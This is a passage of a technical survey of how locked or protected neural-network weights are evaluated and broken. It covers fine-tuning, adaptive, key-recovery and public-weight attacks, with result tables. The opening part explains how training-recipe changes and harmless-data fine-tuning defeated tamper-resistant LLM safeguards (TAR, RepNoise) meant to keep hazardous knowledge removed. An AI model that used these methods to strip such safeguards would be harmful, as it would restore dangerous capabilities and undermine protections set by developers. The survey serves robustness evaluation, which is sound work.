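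Qi and colleagues then replaced both teams' custom training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. The attacks became more consistent, and the RepNoise model resisted them no better than the ordinary model did. One likely reason is that the original RepNoise code also trained the model to predict padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. The researchers also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test examples appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. This overlap could have biased the results either way, because both the defence and the attack used most of the test examples.

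The most instructive change was to the learning rate schedule. One attack on TAR sometimes failed with a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant rate. With a 100-step warm-up and then a gradual decline, it succeeded consistently, using about the same amount of compute. Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the first few updates, when very large gradients made the loss jump. They suspect that much of TAR's effectiveness came from this instability. If so, the original tests measured how well TAR disrupted one training recipe.

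Averaging results over many attacks can hide the few that succeed. TAR's designers tested 28 attacks and reported the average, although the two that used LoRA largely broke the safeguard. For example, if the two LoRA attacks score 60% and the other 26 score 25%, the average is 27.5%. That looks like near-total protection, but a real attacker would use LoRA. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case for the defender.

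Even the score before fine-tuning can be misleadingly low. An early version of the TAR model scored close to chance when evaluators compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. The equivalent check for a locked classifier is to look at which wrong labels it gives. If it consistently confuses the classes in the same way, an attacker can correct its outputs by relabeling them, without any fine-tuning.

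Finally, the attacker's data didn't have to match the removed ability. Fine-tuning on biology texts that the TAR model was meant to retain largely restored the hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had much the same effect on RepNoise. Someone testing a protected model should therefore include a low-effort attack with public images from other tasks.

### Adapting the attack to the lock

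Even a well-tuned standard attack can fail if the lock breaks one of its assumptions. *TraintoDefend*, a defence against attackers who reconstruct a network's weights by querying it, makes neurons resemble one another so that the attacker's software cannot sort them. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) changes the sorting rule and removes the reported barrier in every model tested. In an adaptive attack, the evaluator deliberately makes this kind of change, using everything they know about the lock except the key.

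Few designers test their own protection methods this way. Wang and colleagues considered several adaptive attacks on AdaLoc, including pruning and inserting small trainable layers, but ran only the fine-tuning attack. For the others, they relied on the earlier analysis of CoreLocker, which covers the model's output before any retraining.

**Seeking the altered weights** tests whether a lock hides where it made its changes. Zhou and colleagues tried a crude version on NNSplitter, pulling all the most extreme weights in to a limit. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the limit began to affect normal weights, and it never reached 50%. Xue and colleagues did better by running their own locking procedure on the locked model to find likely targets, calculating how much the owner would have changed each one, and reversing the change:

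| Dataset | Locked | After fine-tuning | After reversing likely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.36% | 51.14% | 56.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.86% | 43.80% | 62.03% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6.94% | 61.66% | 63.92% |

The adaptive attack beat fine-tuning on every dataset, but Xue and colleagues still described AdvParams as robust to the adaptive attack. They did not combine the two attacks. A model at 62% is a much better starting point for fine-tuning than one at 11%, so the obvious next test is to run the adaptive attack first and then fine-tune.

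**Favouring sparse corrections** tests whether the owner changed too few weights. In the linear example, an attacker who looked for a correction with many zeros needed about 140 examples instead of 10,000. To try this on a neural network, the evaluator keeps the locked weights $v$ fixed and trains a correction $d$ that starts at zero, minimising

$$L(v + d) + \lambda \sum_i |d_i|$$

After each ordinary update, every entry of $d$ moves towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero if it would cross. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the step is 0.001, so an entry of 0.0004 becomes zero and one of 0.03 becomes 0.029. Only weights that the data push persistently in one direction end up changing. If the owner added a low-rank mask instead, LoRA is a better match because it learns a low-rank correction.

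Resetting suspect layers tests whether the rest of the network is still useful. The evaluator gives one layer new random values, trains briefly, records the accuracy and repeats this for each layer. A large improvement suggests that the layer held much of the damage. Resetting also replaces zeroed filters, which gradient descent alone may never revive. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* describes a similar attack on DLR-Lock, in which the attacker relearns the replaced layers and copies everything else.

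**Borrowing public weights** tests whether the private model is too similar to the public one it came from. The Collapse attack in *Understanding the Security Boundary* compares each locked weight with its public counterpart. After correcting for any rescaling, it flags the weights whose difference from the public value is unusual for their row and column. It replaces those weights with the public values and fine-tunes the resulting model on at most 1% of the task's data.

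In a test on a language model, over 99% of the weights Collapse flagged were ones the lock had changed, and it missed fewer than 1% of the changed weights. On a CIFAR-100 model locked with NNSplitter's method, starting from the locked weights gave 1.94% accuracy, fine-tuning the public model gave 68.44%, and Collapse gave 90.28%, almost the same as the unlocked model. These are single runs, but seed variation is unlikely to explain the 88-point gap between Collapse and starting from the locked weights. Collapse needs a public model from which the locked one was derived, so these results are weak evidence about models trained from scratch.

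The same paper proposes a stronger scheme, against which Collapse reached only 53.40% on this task. Fine-tuning the public model scored 15 points higher, so the result mostly shows that Collapse is poorly suited to attacking the new scheme.

ArrowCloak is another defense that stopped the attack it was designed against but failed against a later one. It hides weights by rescaling the columns of each weight matrix, adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column, and shuffling them. This stopped an earlier attack that matched columns to a public model by their direction. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, analyzed all the columns together instead. Because the columns share the secret vector, a standard matrix decomposition can estimate its direction and remove it, after which the columns can be matched to the public model again. This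 attack recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order in six tests, without any queries or training data, and the rebuilt classifiers' accuracy was within 1.59 points of the originals'.

A model owner using ArrowCloak could add more secret vectors. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 512, the rebuilt model's agreement with the original fell from 95.53% to 48.05% of inputs. But the attack still recovered 99.98% of the order, and it involved no fine-tuning. An evaluator with even a small dataset should fine-tune the rebuilt model before concluding that the extra vectors protect the original.

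**Estimating the key** tests whether a partly correct key gives a partly working model. If it does, the attacker can work out the key piece by piece, as in AprilPyone and Kiya's swapping search. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) does this to a digit classifier whose weights take only two values. The owner has swapped columns of weights wherever a key bit is 1. The attacker guesses one bit at a time and keeps the guess that slightly raises accuracy. Across 100 locked versions, this took a couple of minutes, recovered 85% of the key and raised accuracy to as much as 93%, compared with the original model's 96%. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the key's length.

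A key can also be guessable because a person chose it. Gao and colleagues attacked ModelLock by trying random style prompts, which gave an average accuracy of 62.82%. When they had a language model guess the prompt from ten leaked images, the average rose to 68.48%. They considered ModelLock robust to these attacks because the correct prompt did at least 20 points better. But neither attack included fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on ten correctly labelled images in roughly the right style might have closed some of the gap.

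### Recovering HPNN's key exactly

The HPNN lock fails completely against an attacker who has an authorised device and can see its numerical outputs. The attacker knows each protected neuron's weights $a$ and bias $b$, but not the key bit $K$ that determines whether the sign of $a \cdot x + b$ is reversed before ReLU. Li and colleagues start by finding an input for which $a \cdot x + b$ is exactly zero. $K$ doesn't affect which inputs give zero, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing.

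They then alter the input slightly so that the sum becomes, say, 0.01. If $K$ is 0, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.01 and the device's final output changes a little. If $K$ is 1, the sum becomes −0.01, the neuron still outputs 0 and the final output stays the same. Comparing the device's outputs for the two inputs reveals the bit. The alteration must leave every other neuron in the layer unchanged, and the attacker can calculate a suitable one from the published weights and the key bits already found in earlier layers.

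Sometimes no such alteration exists, for example when an earlier layer has too few neurons. Li and colleagues then replace each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and train only those numbers to match the device's outputs. To check a finished layer, they calculate where the neurons in the next layer should switch on and look for matching bends in the device's output. If most of the bends are missing, they flip the least certain bits and check again.

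They recovered every bit in all 12 tests, including these with the longest keys:

| Network and dataset | Key bits | Accuracy with wrong keys | Accuracy with recovered key | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 128 | 7.5% | 98.1% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 128 | 16.4% | 99.0% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
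| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.0% | 98.9% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The attack needs the device's full output, because a tiny change in one neuron rarely changes the predicted label. The Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked returned only labels, and a device that did the same would block this version of the attack.

An attacker with no device can still train only the signs, using labelled images in place of the device's outputs. In the fully connected network with a 64-bit key, the attacker then has to find 64 numbers instead of adjusting about 218,000 weights. When Li and colleagues trained only the signs on the device's outputs for 1,000 inputs, they got 93.8% of the key bits right and reached 78.6% accuracy. On ResNet-18, the same method got fewer than 59% of the bits right, barely better than guessing.

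An attacker had little accuracy to recover on the two larger networks. Random wrong keys left ResNet-18 within 0.3 points of its full accuracy, probably because the owner had protected only 196 of its neurons. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported accuracy drops of more than 70% for HPNN, so HPNN's effect depends heavily on how many neurons the owner protects. An evaluator should measure the locked accuracy of the exact model under test before using any GPU-hours to repair it.

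## How much data recovery has taken in image models

Fine-tuning attacks on locked image models have reached accuracies ranging from chance to almost that of the original model, and the share of the training data the attacker has predicts the result poorly. One attack reached 87.43% on CIFAR-10 with 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set, while another remained at chance accuracy with 5,000 images.

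Most of the measurements come from the designers of the locks. In *Deep-Lock*, Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020) encrypt each weight separately, combining its bits with a key and then replacing them according to a fixed table. They also quote the results of a 10% attack on HPNN. In *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps*, Ito, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) lock models that assign a class to every pixel of an image, using a secret order for the channels of one feature map as the key.

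| Lock | Model and dataset | Attacker's images | Epochs | Locked | Recovered | With key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling, 4 × 4 blocks | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100 (0.2%) | 30 | 20.23% | 12.69% | 92.58% |
| | | 500 (1%) | 30 | 20.23% | 38.33% | 92.58% |
| | | 1,000 (2%) | 30 | 20.23% | 46.73% | 92.58% |
| | | 10,000 (20%) | 30 | 20.23% | 86.31% | 92.58% |
| Pixel shuffling, 4 × 4 blocks | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 100 (0.2%) | 30 | 4.90% | 2.65% | 72.05% |
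| | | 500 (1%) | 30 | 4.90% | 8.52% | 72.05% |
| | | 1,000 (2%) | 30 | 4.90% | 12.30% | 72.05% |
| | | 10,000 (20%) | 30 | 4.90% | 58.99% | 72.05% |
| Feature-map shuffle after the first convolution | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (2%) | 30 | 9.94% | 69.42% | 94.83% |
| Feature-map shuffle after the last group of layers | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100 (0.2%) | 30 | 1.30% | 87.43% | 95.21% |
| | | 1,000 (2%) | 30 | 1.30% | 94.63% | 95.21% |
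| HPNN | Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 (10%) | – | – | 82.43% | – |
| HPNN | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | – | – | 78.53% | – |
| Deep-Lock | Small network, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | – | about 10% | about 10% | – |
| AdvParams | DenseNet, Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 (1.7%) | 100 | 10.36% | 51.14% | 91.01% |
| AdvParams | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (2%) | 100 | 10.86% | 43.80% | 92.02% |
| NNSplitter | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | – | 10.78% | 48.75% | 92.39% |
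| CoreLocker | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 (5%) | – | 10% | about 25% | 93.52% |
| | | 5,000 (10%) | – | 10% | about 40% | 93.52% |
| Scrambled weights, first layer | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | – | 11.12% | 30.06% | 93.59% |
| Scrambled weights, 15 layers | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | – | 10.02% | 14.71% | 93.59% |
| Channel shuffle | FCN, VOC2012 | 66 (5%) | – | 3.49 | 27.02 | 59.24 |
| | | 132 (10%) | – | 3.49 | 41.70 | 59.24 |
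| Channel shuffle | DeepLabv3, VOC2012 | 66 (5%) | – | 3.49 | 29.78 | 65.43 |
| | | 132 (10%) | – | 3.49 | 46.19 | 65.43 |

A dash marks a number missing from the main account of the test. The locked accuracy for pixel shuffling is the average accuracy with a wrong key. The VOC2012 rows give a segmentation score out of 100 instead of accuracy.

The percentages for AdvParams aren't directly comparable with most others, because Xue and colleagues gave their attacker 10% of the test set, whereas most other tests use a share of the training set. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, that 10% is 1,000 images, or about 2% of the number in the training set, and the model had never been trained on any of them. NNSplitter's 10% is 5,000 images.

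### How the attacks compare with training from scratch

The designers mostly judged their locks by how far the recovered accuracy fell short of the original. Only HPNN's tests included a baseline trained from scratch. For the others, the coreset survey's learning curve for CIFAR-10 is a rough substitute, although a tenth of the labels in that data are wrong. The figure for 1,000 images is interpolated between the figures for 500 and 2,500.

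| Images | From scratch | Attacks that scored lower | Attacks that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.6% | Scrambled first layer (30.06%) | Pixel shuffling (38.33%), feature-map shuffle after the first convolution (55.38%) or the last group (73.28%) |
| 1,000 | about 44% | AdvParams (43.80%) | Pixel shuffling (46.73%), feature-map shuffle after the first convolution (69.42%) or the last group (94.63%) |
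| 2,500 | 57.2% | CoreLocker (25 to 27%) | |
| 5,000 | 67.8% | Deep-Lock (about 10%), CoreLocker (34 to 40%), NNSplitter (48.75%) | HPNN (78.53%) |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | | Pixel shuffling (86.31%) |

Correct labels would raise the baseline. Moser and colleagues' clean, well-chosen subset of 10,000 images gave 87.3%, nearly eight points above the survey's figure. An increase that large would eliminate the small leads of the pixel-shuffling attacks and most of HPNN's. Only the attacks on shuffled feature maps beat the baseline by so much that the locked weights must have helped.

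The low scores are hard to interpret. CoreLocker leaves 95% of the filters untouched, yet an attacker with 5,000 images ended about 30 points below what a new network would reach. Wang and colleagues ran each CoreLocker attack three times on fresh random samples, and the results for VGG-19 varied by about nine points in either direction. They attribute the variation to some images being more useful than others. Another possible cause is that ordinary gradient descent cannot revive the zeroed filters, so each run compensated for them differently.

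NNSplitter's result has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues changed 876 of the VGG-11's 28 million weights, and their attacker finished 19 points below the curve. A VGG-11 may learn less from 5,000 images than the ResNet-18 used in most of these comparisons, but an attacker who discards the weights can also choose a better architecture.

In the most extreme case, Deep-Lock, Alam and colleagues found that accuracy never rose above chance during fine-tuning, and took this as evidence of robustness. The lock replaces every weight, so the locked model may well contain nothing useful to an attacker. But an attacker who reset the network to ordinary random values and trained on the same 5,000 images should get well over 60%. The attack probably did so much worse because of its starting values. If the encrypted weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers and their bits look random, about 4,900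 of the CIFAR-10 model's 1.25 million weights are infinite or not numbers at all, and training cannot proceed from those values. The attacker's gain over baseline may therefore be zero, but the 10% accuracy greatly overstates what the lock prevents.

### Pixel shuffling from 100 to 10,000 images

MaungMaung and Kiya ran the most complete series, with four dataset sizes on both CIFAR collections. Their attacker knows the block size and the type of transformation but not the key, so the attacker creates a new key, shuffles the available images with it and trains the stolen model on them.

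Fine-tuning on 100 images made the model worse. It scored 12.69% on CIFAR-10 after the attack, compared with an average of 20.23% for wrong keys on the original model. On CIFAR-100, the score fell from 4.90% to 2.65%. A competent attacker would notice the drop on a few held-out images and keep the original weights.

The larger datasets also involved more training. If the attack used the original training's batch size of 128, the 30 epochs amounted to 30 updates with 100 images, 240 with 1,000 and about 2,370 with 10,000. The jump from 46.73% to 86.31% therefore reflects both ten times the data and about ten times the updates, and these results don't show how much performance an attacker would have recovered with 1,000 images and 2,370 updates.

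MaungMaung and Kiya concluded that the lock is robust because even the best attack stayed below the accuracy with the correct key. By that standard the lock would also have passed if the attacker had reached 92%. The recovered share at 10,000 images is

$$\frac{86.31 - 20.23}{92.58 - 20.23} \approx 91\%$$

on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The from-scratch comparison is kinder to the lock, since 86.31% is about what 10,000 clean images would give without the stolen model.

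Combining shuffling with pixel encryption multiplies the number of possible keys by $2^{48}$, yet the combination was easier to repair with little data. With 1,000 images, the attacker reached 55.11% on CIFAR-10 and 29.83% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.73% and 12.30% for shuffling alone. With 10,000 images, the attacker scored two to three points lower on the combination than on shuffling alone. The pattern appears on both datasets, so it is unlikely to be chance, though its cause is unclear. Adding a second layer of encryption did not reliably increase the amount of data the attacker needed.

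### The same lock under a different attack

An attacker wants a model that works on ordinary photographs, and the simplest way to get one is to train on ordinary photographs, which requires no new key. AprilPyone and Kiya published attacks both with and without a new key on the shuffling of 2 × 2 blocks. In *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020), they trained the stolen model to accept a forged key. In the feature-map paper the following year, they fine-tuned it to remove the key altogether, presumably by leaving the images unshuffled.

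| Attacker's images | Forging a new key (2020) | Removing the key (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.59% | 33.89% |
| 500 | 34.44% | 70.69% |
| 1,000 | 46.45% | 78.01% |

Both locked models were ResNet-18s that scored about 94.7% with the correct key and between 31% and 35% on ordinary images. Both attacks ran for 30 epochs, but the second did 32 points better with 1,000 images.

On the survey's curve, the forged-key result matches a new model trained on about 1,200 images, so the stolen weights appear to help the attacker very little. The key-removal result matches one trained on about 9,000. Clean labels would shrink both numbers, but the same protection would still appear to hold in one test and fail badly in the other, with the same amount of data. Part of the difference may come from the training settings, because the 2020 paper does not give the attack's learning rate. Even then, the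 owner would still be at risk, because an attacker can choose the settings too.

The longer series for 4 × 4 blocks used only the forged-key attack, and its results were close to the from-scratch curve at every size above 100. Key removal might do much better there as well.

### Does locking the first layer help?

The researchers appear to disagree about where a lock protects a model best. AprilPyone and Kiya found that shuffling the feature map after the first convolution resisted fine-tuning better than shuffling any later one. Zhou and colleagues changed only the first layer of VGG-11 models and found that fine-tuning undid the changes. Pan and colleagues scrambled one layer of a small network at a time and found the first convolution the easiest to repair.

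Pan and colleagues' results on Fashion-MNIST show the effect most clearly:

| Scrambled layer | Parameters | Locked | Recovered with 1% | Recovered with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 320 | 29.10% | 79.85% | 86.24% |
| Second convolution | 18,496 | 13.75% | 74.36% | 83.50% |
| First fully connected layer | 147,584 | 10.38% | 70.89% | 82.50% |
| Last fully connected layer | 1,290 | 11.00% | 72.45% | 82.15% |

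The paper attributes the easier repair of the first convolution to its having the fewest parameters and lying farthest from the output. The number of parameters cannot be the whole reason, because the last layer also has very few and was among the hardest to repair with 1% of the data. The first convolution also started from a higher locked accuracy, so scrambling it had done less damage.

Differences in how each lock affects the rest of the network explain most of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, start with a trained model and spoil its first layer. The later layers are still tuned to ordinary features, such as edges and patches of colour. The attacker has to relearn a few small filters (32 in Pan and colleagues' network), and the later layers provide a strong signal about what those filters should produce.

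AprilPyone and Kiya instead leave the first layer's weights in place and shuffle its output during training, so all the later layers learn to work with shuffled features. When an attacker runs the model without the shuffle, the first layer still works correctly, but the later layers receive features in an order they weren't trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning must then adapt nearly the whole network. If the shuffle comes after the last group of layers, only an averaging step and one fully connected layer follow it. The attacker can then adapt the model by retraining just that fully connected layer, which has 5,130 parameters in a ten-class ResNet-18.

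The attack generally recovered more performance the later the shuffle came in the network. With 1,000 images, it reached 69.42% when the shuffle came after the first convolution, 78.54% after the first group of layers, 74.94% after the second, 80.99% after the third and 94.63% after the last. For a designer, it is therefore useful to know how much of the network has adapted to the secret, which the phrase "locking the first layer" does not specify.

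Even with the shuffle in its best position, the attack reached 69.42%, some 25 points above the from-scratch curve, which needs about 5,500 images to reach that level. The attack was also simple. The shuffle rearranges 256 values at a time, always in the same order, so an attacker who suspects its position could instead insert a layer of 256 × 256 weights there, which can represent the secret order, and train only those 65,536 numbers. AprilPyone and Kiya's swapping search reached only 20.17% here, but they did not try learning the order by gradient descent.

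One entry in their results is too low. For the shuffle after the last group, accuracy was 87.43% with 100 images, 73.28% with 500 and 94.63% with 1,000. An attacker with 500 images can train on just 100 of them and so reach at least 87.43%. The 73.28% must reflect an unlucky run or unsuitable settings.

Pan and colleagues' test on VGG-16 is another example of a weak attack. They scrambled the model's first 1,792 parameters, about 0.01% of the total, and an attacker with 500 images recovered only 30.06% on CIFAR-10. That is less than training from scratch would give, even though all the other layers were intact. As they scrambled more layers, the score fell steadily to 14.71%, which they interpreted as growing resistance. A stronger attack on the first-layer version would freeze the intact layers and train only the 1,792 scrambled parameters. Until someone runs that attack, the 30.06% result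 is weak evidence of how hard the damage is to repair.

### Segmentation with 66 and 132 images

Segmentation models need a different score because most of a photograph is background. For each class, the intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pixels that the model labels correctly by the number that belong to the class, according to either the model or the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

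Here $TP$ is the number of pixels of the class that the model labelled correctly, $FP$ the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and $FN$ the number it missed. The mean IoU is the average IoU over all classes. VOC2012 has 20 kinds of object plus background. A model that labels every pixel "background" scores zero on the 20 objects, so the locked score of 3.49 implies that background covers about 73% of the pixels ($73.3/21 \approx 3.49$). Ito and colleagues' sample predictions do show only background.

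The training set had only 1,318 images, so an attacker with 10% of it has 132. Fine-tuning on those recovered 69% of the lost score for both models, and fine-tuning on 66 images recovered 42%. Each image comes with 65,536 labelled pixels, so comparing image counts with the CIFAR-10 tests, which used thousands of images, understates how much information this attacker has. The extra information is much less than the pixel count implies, because neighbouring pixels usually share a label.

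The lock's contribution is hard to isolate in this test. Both models started from a public ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which an attacker could also download. Because the test has no baseline that fine-tunes this public network directly, it can't show how much of the 41.70 came from the stolen weights and how much an attacker could have reached without them.

The position of the shuffle also favours the attacker. Ito and colleagues shuffled the feature map just before the final convolution because the model with the key kept its full performance there. They explain that a neighbouring convolution can easily cancel the shuffle, whereas the ResNet's shortcut connections make this harder at earlier positions. An attacker can use the same property by retraining only the final convolution, which in the FCN model combines 512 channels into 21 class scores and has 10,773 parameters. Retraining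 it could in principle restore the full score, since all the earlier layers already compute the right features. This targeted attack should be tested alongside the general fine-tuning that Ito and colleagues ran.

### Soft locks and repair without data

The soft locks of Clifford and colleagues target the compressed versions of a model that many devices need for speed. The owner fine-tunes the model with the loss

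$$L(f_{p_1}) + \lambda\,\bigl(\epsilon - L(f_{p_2})\bigr)^2$$

where $f_{p}$ is the model after pruning a share $p$ of its smallest weights. The first term keeps the model accurate at the authorised level $p_1$. The second pushes its loss at the unauthorised level $p_2$ towards a high target $\epsilon$, which Clifford and colleagues set to 5. On CIFAR-100, a uniform guess over the classes has a loss of 4.6, so the pruned model should do no better than guessing. A locked ResNet-18 duly scored 76% on authorised hardware and about 1% when someone removed half of its weights.

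They retrained the pruned model to break the lock. With half of the weights removed, most of the accuracy returned after about five epochs. With 5% or 25% removed, retraining never quite matched an unlocked model pruned to the same level. The curves are plotted against epochs, so they show the effect of training time more than of scarce data. If each epoch covered the full CIFAR-100 training set, five epochs processed 250,000 images, counting repeats, and an attacker with the full set could have trained a new model. In that case, the failures at 5% and 25% probably reflect the retraining recipe rather than a lack of data.

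Some of these locks could be partly undone without any data. Clifford and colleagues suspected that the locked state occupied only a small region of the possible weights, so they added random noise to the weights of CIFAR-10 models, scaled to the normal spread of each group of weights. This restored much of the accuracy on unauthorised hardware in some set-ups but did almost nothing in others, and they concluded that owners must choose the lock's settings carefully. A recovery test should include this attack because it takes almost no effort. The attacker can also leave the model unpruned and accept that it runs more slowly. In their measurements, emulating the missing hardware support made a single large matrix multiplication take 2.65 times as long.

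### Why adaptation to a new dataset is a different test

Some of the highest recovery figures come from a test with a different purpose. Wang and colleagues compared AdaLoc with older locks after adapting models to new datasets, and found that someone without the key could still get 76 to 93% accuracy from models with the older locks. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 87.01%, apparently for CIFAR-100 alone. These figures do not by themselves show that fine-tuning removes nearly all older locks.

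These figures describe routine maintenance, in which an owner or customer updates a deployed model for a new task by training all of its weights on the whole of the new dataset. The update overwrites the lock as a side effect, and anyone who then copies the file has a working model. AdaLoc was designed to address this problem, which is a serious practical one for owners who update their models every week. The figures do not measure what a thief could do with 500 images, because the person doing the training has plenty of data. That person would probably have reached a similar score by fine-tuning a public model.

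In a related test, MaungMaung and Kiya played the thief, taking ResNet-18s locked for CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning them for CIFAR-10 with ordinary images, apparently using the full training set. The model locked by pixel shuffling reached 83.46%, and an unprotected one reached 90.60%, so the lock lowered the thief's accuracy by about seven points. But the same architecture reaches 95.45% when trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so even the unprotected model was a poor starting point under this recipe. The learning rate began at 0.001 and fell by a factor of ten every seven epochs, which left little room for large changes after the first seven.

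The more informative half of that test froze all the layers except the last. The unprotected model then reached 72.85%, the pixel-shuffling model 44.14% and a model with all three transformations 26.47%. These scores measure how useful the locked features are for ordinary images before fine-tuning changes them. Their ordering suggests that combining transformations makes the features less useful, even though it did not help against small datasets.

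### What determines the amount of data

The number of classes affects how much accuracy an attacker can recover. With 1,000 images, the attack on pixel shuffling recovered 37% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 11% on CIFAR-100. With 100 images per class, it recovered more on CIFAR-100 (81%, from 10,000 images) than on CIFAR-10 (37%, from 1,000 images). Extra classes make the final decision harder, but images of one class also help the network learn features it needs for the others. The longer training with 10,000 images probably also contributed to the higher recovery on CIFAR-100.

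Image size can matter more than either. A 2 × 2 shuffle visibly disturbs a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR photograph but hardly affects the shapes in a photograph several hundred pixels wide. When MaungMaung and Kiya applied this lock to an ImageNet classifier, its accuracy was still 46.57% with a wrong key and 40.35% with no key, compared with 73.00% with the correct key. Chance accuracy for ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 0.1%. An attacker therefore starts with more than half of the correct-key accuracy without any training images. Larger blocks helped on ImageNet, reducing wrong-key accuracy to 13.06% for 4 × 4 blocks and 1.25% for 8 × 8. On CIFAR-10, larger blocks weakened a different lock, which inverts selected pixel values. With 16 × 16 blocks, the model was still 88.27% accurate with wrong keys, so the lock gave almost no protection.

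The share of weights a protection alters predicts very little about how hard the model is to repair. The feature-map shuffle alters none of the stored weights after training, and the attacker's results with 1,000 images range from 69% to 95%, depending on the shuffle's position. AdvParams alters 0.006% of a CIFAR-10 model's weights, and its attacker reached 44% with 1,000 images. Zhou and colleagues found that resetting 5,504 normalisation values was easier to repair than changing 876 weights. The share of altered weights indicates the size of the key, which matters for storage, but the difficulty of repair depends on what those weights did and whether the attacker can find them or do without them.

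Compression makes such percentages even less comparable. Suppose a layer has a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, and the owner stores it as the product of a 1,000 × 20 matrix and a 20 × 1,000 matrix, which reduces the stored numbers from a million to 40,000. Hiding one of the two matrices hides half of the stored numbers, or 2% of the original count. Each hidden number influences 1,000 entries of the full matrix, so hiding a few does widespread damage. But the attacker has only 20,000 numbers to relearn, and the exposed matrix narrows down what they can be. If an owner found that hiding 5% was enough for an uncompressed model, they would have to measure again after compressing it.

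Pre-training probably has the largest effect. With at most 500 images, the Collapse attack brought a locked CIFAR-100 model to 90.28% by using weights from the public model it was built on. MaungMaung and Kiya's attacker had twenty times as many images and reached 58.99%. The locks and architectures also differ, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large enough that a test on a model trained from scratch is a poor guide to how much data an attacker needs to recover a model built on a public one.

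### Whether there is a threshold

No single fraction of the training set separates safe locks from broken ones. With 2% of the training set, published attacks have reached accuracies from 9.62% on CIFAR-100 to 96.15% on handwritten digits. With 10%, accuracies range from chance on Deep-Lock to 98.78% on a handwritten-digit classifier whose first convolution Pan and colleagues had scrambled.

With enough data, an attacker can reach the target accuracy without the locked model, and no lock can prevent that. The amount of data needed is the closest thing to a common limit, though it varies with the dataset and the target. On the survey's curve, that amount is slightly above 10,000 images, or 20% of the training set, for a target of 80% on CIFAR-10. Clean labels would lower it.

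Below that point, successful attacks give upper bounds on how many images an attacker needs to defeat particular locks. For the same 80% target, 100 images are enough when the feature-map shuffle follows the last group of layers, and 1,000 are enough when it follows the third group. A thousand are also enough for the lock that encrypts selected pixels in 2 × 2 blocks, where the attack reached 80.86%. For pixel shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks, the best published bound is 10,000 images, close to the point where the stolen weights stop helping. AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker have no published bound from ordinary fine-tuning because none of the attacks on their CIFAR-10 models reached 80%. Those attacks also failed to beat training from scratch, so the bounds are probably missing because the attacks were weak, not because the locks are strong.

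## Testing protected language and image-generation models

Recovery is harder to measure for a language model than for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which learns one task from 50,000 images. This is because a language model learns from a vast amount of text, often undisclosed, and can do many tasks, such as translating, writing code and answering questions about medicine.

When a developer hasn't disclosed a model's training corpus, nobody else can work out what share of it an attacker holds. This is true of Qwen3, the family of open models that Sakamoto and colleagues tested in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. For such models, the attacker's data should be measured in tokens, documents or images.

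### One score can hide lost abilities

Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Recovered shares computed from raw perplexity are misleading. Suppose that a lock raises a model's perplexity from 7 to 8,800 and an attacker brings it back to 100. The recovered share is 99%, although a model with a perplexity of 100 writes very poor text. It is better to use the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity:

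$$\frac{\ln 8{,}800 - \ln 100}{\ln 8{,}800 - \ln 7} \approx 63\%$$

Even the loss can miss a serious decline. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers in Qwen3 models and trained the replacements to behave like the originals. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, perplexity on the web text used for this training was the same as before (11.94, compared with 11.95). But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 55.4% to 48.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model lost more, and unevenly:

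| Test | Chance | Original | After replacement | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 73.0% | 58.1% | 69% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25% | 56.7% | 49.7% | 78% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next event) | 25% | 74.9% | 70.1% | 90% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 77.8% | 75.7% | 92% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 101% |

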